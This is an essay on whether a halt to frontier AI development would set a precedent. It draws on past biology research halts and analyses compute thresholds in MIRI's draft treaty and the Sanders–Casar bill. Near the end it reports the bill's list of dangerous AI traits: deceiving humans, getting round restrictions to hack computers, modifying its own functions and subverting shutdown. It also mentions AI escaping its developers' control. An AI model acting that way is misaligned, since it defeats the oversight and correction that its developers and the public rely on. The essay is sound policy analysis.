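Biosafety committees cover a much wider range of work. Any institution that receives money for genetic engineering research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical science, must have one. Each committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher describes the planned experiment to the committee, which decides how dangerous it is and what containment it needs, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with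 filtered air. For most risky experiments, the researcher cannot start until the committee approves. A draft policy, which NIH (2026) compared with the present rules in August, would extend this review to all biological hazards. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency also promised less paperwork for low-risk research. The committees can refuse a proposal, but they usually work to make it safe enough to go ahead.

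In July 2026, the United States changed its policy on dual-use research, meaning work that could help as well as harm, to forbid federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a pathogen in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, infect new hosts or evade vaccines. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

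Under the policy, a scientist who applies for funding must state in writing whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution must assess the risks and benefits and draw up a plan that changes the experiment to prevent the forbidden outcome. An independent national board reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. If the work later moves towards a forbidden outcome, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

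This is the closest existing parallel to a halt on AI research, because it forbids an outcome regardless of the scientist's motive. It also sets a far lower bar than the special-case reply. The harm need only be a "significant negative societal consequence", and the US government gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The present administration opposes halting AI, but it has already claimed the right to stop research it pays for on the basis of a forecast, which is the kind of right that some people fear an AI halt would establish.

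Even so, the policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and banning that would need a new law, as Jones Day (2026) noted in November. It also allows purely computational research unless a country or organisation of concern is involved, so a biologist may design a more dangerous virus on a computer as long as nobody makes it. MIRI's draft would forbid the AI equivalent of that design work. Some biologists find even the present limits too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps doctors detect and treat disease.

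### Weapons treaties and peaceful purposes

The two weapons conventions do forbid a goal. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, states may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same idea to toxic chemicals and adds international inspectors. What each convention allows depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a country may make up to a tonne a year of the most lethal chemicals for research, medicine and protection. American criminal law similarly punishes possession of a biological agent that is not reasonably justified by "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose, according to NIH's *USA Patriot Act*.

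A test of purpose would be useless against superintelligence. The companies say they want to cure diseases and make everyone richer, and they are probably sincere. The danger is that the system would escape their control however good their intentions were. A ban would therefore have to forbid building the system for any purpose, which would make it stricter in this respect than the treaties its defenders cite. Scher also acknowledges that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and that most people don't yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nerve gas. He mentions one difference in his favour: a country that builds a bomb gains an advantage over its enemies, but a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control destroys itself too.

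Hunt's example of IVF supports licensing even more clearly. Britain passed its law on IVF only in 1990, 12 years after the first IVF baby was born. The law created an authority that licenses clinics and embryo research, and it bans a few practices outright, such as keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A law on AI could take the same form, with licences for most advanced work and a flat ban on building superintelligence. The existing controls are a good precedent for the licences, but defenders have to rely mainly on the argument about extinction to justify the ban.

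### What the select-agent rules cost

Licensing has drawbacks too, and a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure them in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team examined what happened to research on anthrax and Ebola after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted the papers published on each organism every year and divided them by US research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

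| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Casman told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that research had become perhaps five times as expensive for anthrax and twice as expensive for Ebola. Research on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new rules, also became more expensive, so part of the increase must have other causes. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

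Even these adjusted figures may be too high. The government greatly increased its spending on the regulated organisms in the same years, and a sudden increase usually produces less research per dollar, because new groups have to learn the subject and equip their laboratories. *Klebsiella* research presumably had no such increase, so the comparison can't correct for this effect. The team also could not match particular grants to particular papers, and called its figures soft.

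Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the total number of papers on the regulated organisms rose under the rules, and that work did not become concentrated in a few privileged institutions, although some had expected it to. But scientists moved in and out of the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research, which suggests that the field lost experienced people. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and drugs.

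The direct cost of compliance varied widely between institutions. When officials published the rules in December 2002, they expected more than 1,500 institutions to pay between $23,400 and $730,400 each in the following year, according to Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Similar costs would matter little to an AI company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but they could drive universities and small firms out of the field. TVW mentions sceptics who already fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the technology giants. A halt on frontier training would not put this burden on small laboratories, since few could afford such training anyway, but everyone would lose whatever the halted work would have produced.

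## What happened after earlier halts to research

If halting one line of research makes the next halt easier, earlier halts should have led to others, in the same field or elsewhere. Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a long AI pause might require a police state, sorted past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that turned into bans that may never end. He placed the recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974, a partial halt to genetic screening in 2013 and the American pause on gain-of-function research in 2014 in the first group, and the bans on nuclear tests above ground, human cloning and heritable gene editing in the second. He expected governments to keep extending a temporary AI pause, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe.

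Barnett asked how long halts last. The precedent objection depends instead on whether one halt leads to others, and a halt could last forever without affecting any other science.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop inserting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

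The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated danger. They kept a few experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 NIH turned the agreement into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

The NIH guidelines were strict at first. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group flew to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for germ warfare research, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the guidelines required more containment than the group could get at home. No accident happened, and NIH began to relax the guidelines that year. Over the next few years it exempted most routine experiments, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. Congress had considered several bills in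 1977 but passed none, despite a fierce local dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. By the end of 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

This is the clearest case of a halt that ended and after which the science thrived. It also had advantages that other halts lack. The people who stopped the work were the ones who wanted to do it, and they had already arranged a meeting to decide how to resume it.

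The guidelines did later expand to cover more kinds of material. In 2013 NIH extended them to synthetic DNA. The replacement that NIH proposed in August 2026 would also cover toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can spread disease) and germs that cause human disease, whether or not anyone had engineered them. According to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules, institutions would seek approval of their procedures every four years instead of filing the membership of their safety committees every year. Rules written for one technique would thus have expanded over fifty years to cover most hazardous biology. This is scope creep in standing controls, but the research itself continues, so it offers little support for predicting more halts.

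### The bird flu moratorium and the 2014 funding pause

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked journals to withhold the details and compared the situation with Asilomar. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

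The researchers' pause lasted a year because governments took longer than expected to write rules. Meanwhile, the advisers withdrew their objection to publishing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. The United States also adopted its first oversight policy for dual-use research, which covered 15 pathogens and toxins. When the researchers ended their moratorium in January 2013, those in countries with rules in place resumed their work.

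The next halt in the field came less than two years later, and this time the government imposed it. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. NIH later let ten of the 21 affected projects resume as exceptions. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department set up a panel to review risky proposals.

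The 2014 pause was applied loosely rather than extended to more research. According to Reason (2025), NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and the panel that followed reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed nearly all of them unchanged. Whether the Wuhan work counted as gain-of-function is disputed. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how NIH managers flagged some of it in 2016 for an internal committee, which let it go ahead. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but its account is consistent with a loosely applied pause. An agency that both funds research and decides what a halt covers has a reason to interpret the halt narrowly.

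### The 2025 order and the projects it stopped

Writing in 2023, Barnett could reasonably class the gain-of-function pause as a halt that ended quickly. But on 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. Many supporters of the order believed that such research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The origin of the virus remains disputed. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argues that the evidence points to animals at a market and that the laboratory theory has served to justify cutting off American science.

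The order covered far more than the 2014 pause. It applied to any infectious agent or toxin, and to seven kinds of outcome, including resistance to useful drugs. In June 2025, NIH told institutions it would accept no requests to exempt work that met the definition (NIH, 2025). Every institution with NIH money had until the end of that month to search its research for projects the agency had missed.

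By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), a research and campaigning organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not covered. In a letter, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. Suspending all of these too would have brought the total to about ten times the 21 projects affected in 2014.

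Tuberculosis research fell under the order because of how microbiologists study drug resistance. They often change a bacterium's genes one at a time, or expose it to a drug, and see which bacteria survive. This can produce a resistant strain, even when the purpose is to find a treatment that defeats resistance. Treatment Action Group found that NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under the clause about resistance and evading detection. Some of the other suspended projects were designed to weaken the bacterium.

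The main dispute is over who was supposed to apply the definition. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says Memoli overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had judged safe, which would be about a quarter of the suspended awards. NIH agrees that he overrode them and defends the decision. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency says it asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list every project that could meet the definition. It says the staff instead "inappropriately" decided which projects did meet it and shortened the list. Memoli then had them submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new policy.

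NIH's position makes sense if the pause is short. Stopping doubtful experiments until somebody has checked them will also stop some harmless ones, and letting experts remove the doubtful cases early would defeat the purpose. But the order gave officials 120 days to write the policy, and they finished in July 2026, more than ten months late. At the end of that month, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that every flagged project would stay paused until the agency had its own rules for applying the policy. NIH does not appear to have lifted the pause since. A grant usually lasts a few years and pays people's salaries, so a suspension of more than a year can end a project that officials would eventually have approved.

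Forty organisations protested in a letter published by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) that the suspensions were "far broader than intended" and had stopped methods that tuberculosis researchers had used safely for more than 40 years. Many of the signatories, who included Treatment Action Group, represent people who depend on NIH grants. But NIH's own account confirms their central complaint, that the agency stopped projects its specialists did not think met the definition.

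This is the strongest evidence of scope creep in any of the cases here. Officials widened the scope without a new law or even a new definition, by asking whether a project could qualify instead of whether it did. The case is weaker evidence that the earlier pause caused the later one. The 2014 pause gave officials a model and a vocabulary, but the 2025 order could plausibly have happened without it and is hard to imagine without Covid.

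### How the 2026 policy changed the ban

The July 2026 policy turned a suspension into a prohibition with no set end, though the government must review it at least every four years. The 2025 order covered research that would "seek or achieve" a forbidden outcome, and the new policy adds research with a substantial risk of achieving one. It also replaces rules that relied mainly on lists of dangerous agents. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that institutions must now assess all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, including work that nobody had considered risky.

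The ban has so far not covered privately funded work of this kind, but institutions that take federal funds must report such work to the US government every year, and the government has asked officials from several agencies to explore ways of restricting it. In less than fifteen years, the field has gone from a voluntary halt on one type of flu experiment to a federal funding ban that could apply to any germ.

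In one respect, however, the policy is more lenient than the order was in practice, because scientists whose projects raise doubts can now go through the independent review board, which they could not do under the 2025 suspensions. The board can also complete an urgent review within 30 days for a public health emergency or a national security need. If the board works quickly, many of the tuberculosis projects might resume.

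Much depends on how officials interpret the new rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous. By contrast, Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) welcomes the room for judgement, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might make. He is right that no list could be complete, but the 2025 suspensions show that a political appointee may be the one making the judgement.

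### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature the next year, and many countries have since outlawed the practice.

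California turned a pause on human cloning into a permanent ban, but its legislators protected related research. In 1997 the legislature prohibited the cloning of people for five years, and in 2002 it made the prohibition permanent. That same year, it declared that research on embryonic stem cells could go ahead in the state, including work that creates cloned embryos for their cells.

Attempts to extend cloning bans have had mixed success. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw cloned embryos even for research, but the Senate never agreed. Australia banned research cloning in 2002, then legalised it under licence in 2006. Scientists kept cloning animals throughout. The limit on cloning people has lasted for nearly thirty years without stopping related research, perhaps because very few scientists wanted to clone people.

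Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In early 2015 rumours spread that laboratories had edited human embryos. A group of American scientists and lawyers published a call to discourage any attempt to make a baby this way while society discussed it. Two of them, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had helped organise Asilomar. In December Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress has attached this ban to the agency's annual funding ever since. When a House subcommittee left the ban out of a draft bill in 2019, the full committee put it back.

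He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited embryos anyway, and in 2018 announced the birth of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing. In 2025 three international organisations in cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium, which shows how little pressure there is within the field to reopen the question.

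The limits on heritable editing have not stopped other gene editing. Britain licensed experiments on edited embryos in 2016, provided that nobody implanted them, and in 2023 its regulator approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood stem cells. Parliament had made an exception to Britain's general ban on heritable changes in 2015, when it legalised mitochondrial donation. In this technique, doctors replace faulty mitochondria, which carry a little DNA of their own, to stop a mother passing on a disease. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after its use.

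In the United States, the ban meant for gene editing also stopped mitochondrial donation, because its wording covers any heritable genetic modification. The FDA had been considering trials of the procedure before Congress acted. As with the tuberculosis studies, the drafters were responding to one frightening experiment but described the forbidden outcome broadly enough to include another kind of research.

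### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that Britain ban growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Parliament included the limit, which was never an emergency measure, in its 1990 law on IVF. At around 14 days an embryo starts to form the structure from which the body develops, and it can no longer split into twins. Warnock wanted a fixed number of days that nobody could argue about, partly to reassure people who feared where embryo research would lead.

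For 26 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab restricted research very little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two groups reported keeping embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopping because of the rule. Pressure to change it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work and suggested that regulators consider it case by case. Britain's fertility regulator proposed an extension to 28 days in 2024, which would require an Act of Parliament.

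Most of the changes around the limit have also favoured researchers. Parliament added new permitted purposes for embryo research in 2001, and in 2008 it allowed embryos that mix human and animal material. In Australia, by contrast, the rules were applied more widely. After scientists there used adult skin to grow balls of cells that resembled early embryos, the licensing committee decided that these counted as embryos under the law. The decision brought research that legislators had not foreseen under the same licences and the same 14-day limit.

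### Outdoor geoengineering experiments

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2010 the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention, which do not include the United States, agreed to a non-binding moratorium with an exception for small scientific studies. Even small studies have had trouble. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a balloon flight for a Harvard project after the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, objected. The flight would only have tested equipment and released nothing. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. That year the city of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that sprayed sea-salt particles from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no significant health risk.

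American states then began to pass bans even though there was no experiment to stop. Tennessee outlawed the release of substances intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind aircraft are secret chemical sprays. Florida's law makes a violation a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. It also abolished the state's permit system for weather modification, so it forbids cloud seeding, which people have used to encourage rain since the 1940s.

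This case fits the precedent objection better than most. A fairly narrow UN agreement included an exception for science. The state laws that came later had no such exception, and they spread from one state to another. But the legislators don't seem to have been following the UN agreement, which many of their voters would have distrusted. Britain moved the other way in 2025, when a government research agency announced funding for several small outdoor experiments.

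### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for mirror bacteria not to be created. Some of them had been working towards creating them, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. As with recombinant DNA, the halt affected the research of some of the people who asked for it. No accident had happened, and most of the signatories thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

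In February 2025 scientists held a conference at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, and many participants supported a ban on making mirror life. Scientists have since argued about whether to stop sooner, before anyone builds a complete mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and stopping before one is built would mean giving up that possible benefit.

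The US funding ban came through the gain-of-function policy. The first of the policy's seven forbidden outcomes is enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, and a footnote specifies that this includes creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson calls the footnote "excellent" and connects it with the scientists' warning. Officials already had a prohibition, a definition and a review process, so they could add another branch of biology with a six-word footnote instead of a separate policy. The existing halt made a new one easier, as Volokh's cost mechanism would predict. The leading experts had also asked for the new halt, so the spread was probably beneficial in this case.

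### Counting the outcomes

The table lists each halt as a separate case. I count a halt as widened only if authorities later applied it, or a successor law, to work that the original did not cover. I count it as copied only if a government used it to impose a halt in another field.

| Halt | Who imposed it | How long | Later loosening | Later widening | Effect on other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
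| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | 7 months | Lifted; guidelines relaxed from 1978 | Only in the guidelines that replaced it | Often cited, including for AI |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Scientists | 1 year | Lifted | None | No clear effect |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | US government | 3 years | Ten exceptions, then lifted | None | Cited for AI |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | US president | Continuing | Review route added in 2026 | Yes, in 2026 | Copied for mirror life |
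| Human cloning, 1997 | Governments | Continuing | Australia allowed research cloning | None lasting | Cited for AI |
| Heritable gene editing | Governments and scientists | Continuing | Britain allowed mitochondrial donation | None | Cited for AI |
| 14-day embryo limit, 1990 | UK Parliament | Continuing | Scientific society dropped its ban in 2021 | Embryo models in Australia | No clear effect |
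| Outdoor geoengineering, 2010 | UN treaty parties, later US states | Continuing | British funding for experiments | Cloud seeding in Florida | No clear effect |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists, then US government | Continuing | None | None yet | No clear effect |

Of the nine halts, three ended and six have become rules or bans with no set end. Three were widened, and one was copied in another field. Eight were loosened in some way, though a few only slightly or in only one country.

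The number of lifted halts depends on how related halts are counted. The bird flu moratorium, the 2014 pause and the 2025 order all concerned the same kind of research. If they count as one episode, recombinant DNA is the only halt out of seven that clearly ended. This supports Barnett's worry about duration more than his own list did, because one of his best examples of a brief halt returned in a broader form two years after he wrote.

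Several of his other examples need correcting. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium covered tests underground as well as above ground, and it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed underground tests, so the lasting ban was narrower than the earlier halt. The "moratorium" on genetic screening was ordinary product regulation, in which the FDA ordered one company, 23andMe, to stop selling its health reports until it had approval, which it began to receive in 2015. Many of the laws against heritable genetic changes date from the 1990s, before anyone proposed a moratorium on gene editing, so they can't be examples of a temporary halt that became permanent.

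Barnett also mentioned Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to the country closing all its reactors. That is a fair warning about temporary measures, but Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and the moratorium came only months after the government had delayed the phase-out.

In all three halts that ended, researchers wanted to resume the work and could do so after a definite next step, such as a conference or a new policy. By contrast, hardly anyone campaigns to clone people. AI resembles the halts that ended in that thousands of researchers and some very rich companies would press to resume work. But it lacks a definite next step if, as Barnett thought, nobody can say what proof of safety would look like.

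These nine cases cannot show how often halts spread. People remember dramatic or long halts and forget a laboratory that stopped for two months and quietly started again. Proposed halts that no government adopted are even harder to find, and research that scientists avoided because they expected trouble leaves no trace. Nearly all the cases are from biology, and none involved stopping a commercial technology in the middle of an investment boom.

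Even if the nine halts were a random sample, we could learn very little from them, because one copied halt in nine is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 48%. Nor can anyone test whether the government would have banned mirror bacteria in 2026 without the gain-of-function policy.

### Asilomar in the argument about AI

Supporters of restraint in AI have drawn on these cases for years. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar and published principles named after the site. In its 2023 letter, the institute argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning, heritable genetic modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cited Asilomar as a case in which scientists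 had kept research from getting ahead of their understanding of its risks. KASU's radio segment *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, broadcast in October 2026, took up the same theme.

A halt in one field can clearly become a precedent in another. People arguing about computing still cite a seven-month halt in molecular biology from half a century ago. But so far these citations have not produced a compulsory halt to AI. The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter, and Congress has passed none of the bills. Within biology, Asilomar inspired scientists to restrain their own work on gene editing and mirror life, which is some evidence that a well-regarded halt makes another voluntary one easier to propose.

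Asilomar is also an odd precedent for a long AI halt, because the scientists there agreed to resume most of the work. That is why Ng could oppose the 2023 pause and still praise Asilomar's containment rules. Homeland Security News Wire adds that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

Governments have mostly imposed halts after something happened in the field concerned. Clinton acted within days of the news about Dolly, the 2014 pause followed laboratory accidents, and the 2025 order followed a pandemic. American bans on geoengineering are the main exception, since legislators were responding partly to something that had not happened. After an AI halt, a politician who wanted to halt another science would probably cite that halt, but judging by these cases, an alarming event in the other science, or a widely believed story about one, would do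 more to get the new halt adopted.

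## Whether a narrow halt can stay narrow

Restrictions in biology have spread within the field more often than to other fields. The same could happen with AI, partly because the amount of computation needed to build a system of a given ability keeps falling. A limit that at first affects a few giant data centres may later have to cover much smaller machines to keep preventing people from building the same systems.

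### MIRI's limits on computation

MIRI's draft agreement sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Anyone could carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities.

The upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train on that scale again. The limits are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and governments could revise them later.

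Another rule would forbid clusters with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. In training, one H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10²² operations and about four years to complete one of 10²⁴. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster allowed could break the training limit only very slowly, so inspectors can ignore small machines.

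### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Both rules measure computing capacity, but the danger depends on what a system can do. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls three-fold each year. After *t* years, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ. It would drop to the monitoring threshold of 10²² when 3ᵗ reached 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

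Anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then build in two weeks what would have taken four years at the start.

The three-fold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the data were compatible with anything from five to 14 months. The 100-fold fall could therefore take between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

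The pace may have picked up since. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR measured ability, not savings in computation, so its result doesn't translate directly into a yearly fall in the computation needed, but it is still a good reason to try faster rates than the draft's.

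| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for 10²⁴ to become 10²² | Total fall after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the draft's assumption) | 4.2 years | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 243-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.4-fold | 36-fold | 7,776-fold |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 4-fold | 256-fold | About 1 million-fold |

This pressure would barely have affected a six-month pause of the kind proposed in 2023, but it would strongly affect a five-year cap.

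These rates all describe unrestricted research, and the draft is meant to slow research down. At the upper end of Scher's guess about the effect of criminal penalties, effort would fall to 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 100-fold fall would take 42 years instead of 4.2. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the fall would take about 13 years. AI systems might also do some of the missing researchers' work.

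### From computing limits to research limits

As algorithms improved, a government that had adopted only a computing limit could either leave it alone and accept that people would build more capable systems under it, or keep lowering it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell three-fold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single H100 after two and a half years, and to roughly one high-end gaming card after four. The limit would be no wider in the sense that it would forbid the same abilities throughout, but it would apply to far more people.

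Scher and colleagues choose a third option, restricting the research that improves the algorithms. They worry about sudden drops in the computation needed as well as the steady yearly fall. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors would have plenty of warning of a steady fall but might have almost none of another drop like that. Someone might also find a quite different approach that needed far less computation from the start.

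The restrictions would also affect lawful training. In the monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, possibly from a fixed list. With such a list, an engineer with a harmless new idea would have to get it added before trying it at that scale. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI but admit that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

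It is a short step from a computing limit to a research ban, and supporters say so openly. They want to restrict research early to avoid the next step, which is monitoring home computers. That is a serious argument for acting early, but a weaker assurance about where restrictions would end. If researchers working in secret, or in a country outside the agreement, kept finding better methods, the pressure to monitor home computers would return, and officials would by then have years of practice at restricting AI.

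MIRI recommends adopting its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding ones as political will grows. Arms control has often worked this way, and each stage would need a new decision. But someone who supports only the first stage should take the published plan as good evidence of what its sponsors will ask for next.

Waiting could make the eventual halt wider too. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system or AI that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards governments would have to control inference (running a finished model) as well as training. Their 2025 draft leaves existing models in use. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, that permission may already be out of date, and a government that adopted the draft in 2027 might also have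 to restrict some existing models.

### The "precursor" traits in S. 5493

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, has a fixed computation threshold. Its permanent ban is based on abilities instead. This avoids the problem that the computation needed for a given ability falls over time, but it makes the ban's wording much more important.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's early September summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The alternative test, whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, changed less. The revised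 definition doesn't specify what counts as a domain or whether the human is an average person or an expert, but today's chatbots are much less likely to meet it.

The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason magazine says the bill lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth may be resistance to being switched off, since the sponsors' early summary mentions "subverting shutdown commands" as a danger for the new department to remove.

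"Could lead to" is a very low standard because it requires no particular probability, whereas the American biology policy requires experts to expect harm with a non-trivial likelihood. The phrase's effect depends largely on whether a court treats the six traits as the whole list or as examples. If they are the whole list, the phrase matters little and the dispute is about what each trait means. If they are examples, officials could add good memory or skill at mathematics, either of which could plausibly contribute to superintelligence. Asking whether research *could* qualify can lead officials to pause it, as NIH did with tuberculosis projects in 2025.

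Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of the traits. It points to the sponsors' own press release (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), in which they say that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI.

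| Trait | Do systems already in use have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Probably, given METR's estimate for Anthropic |
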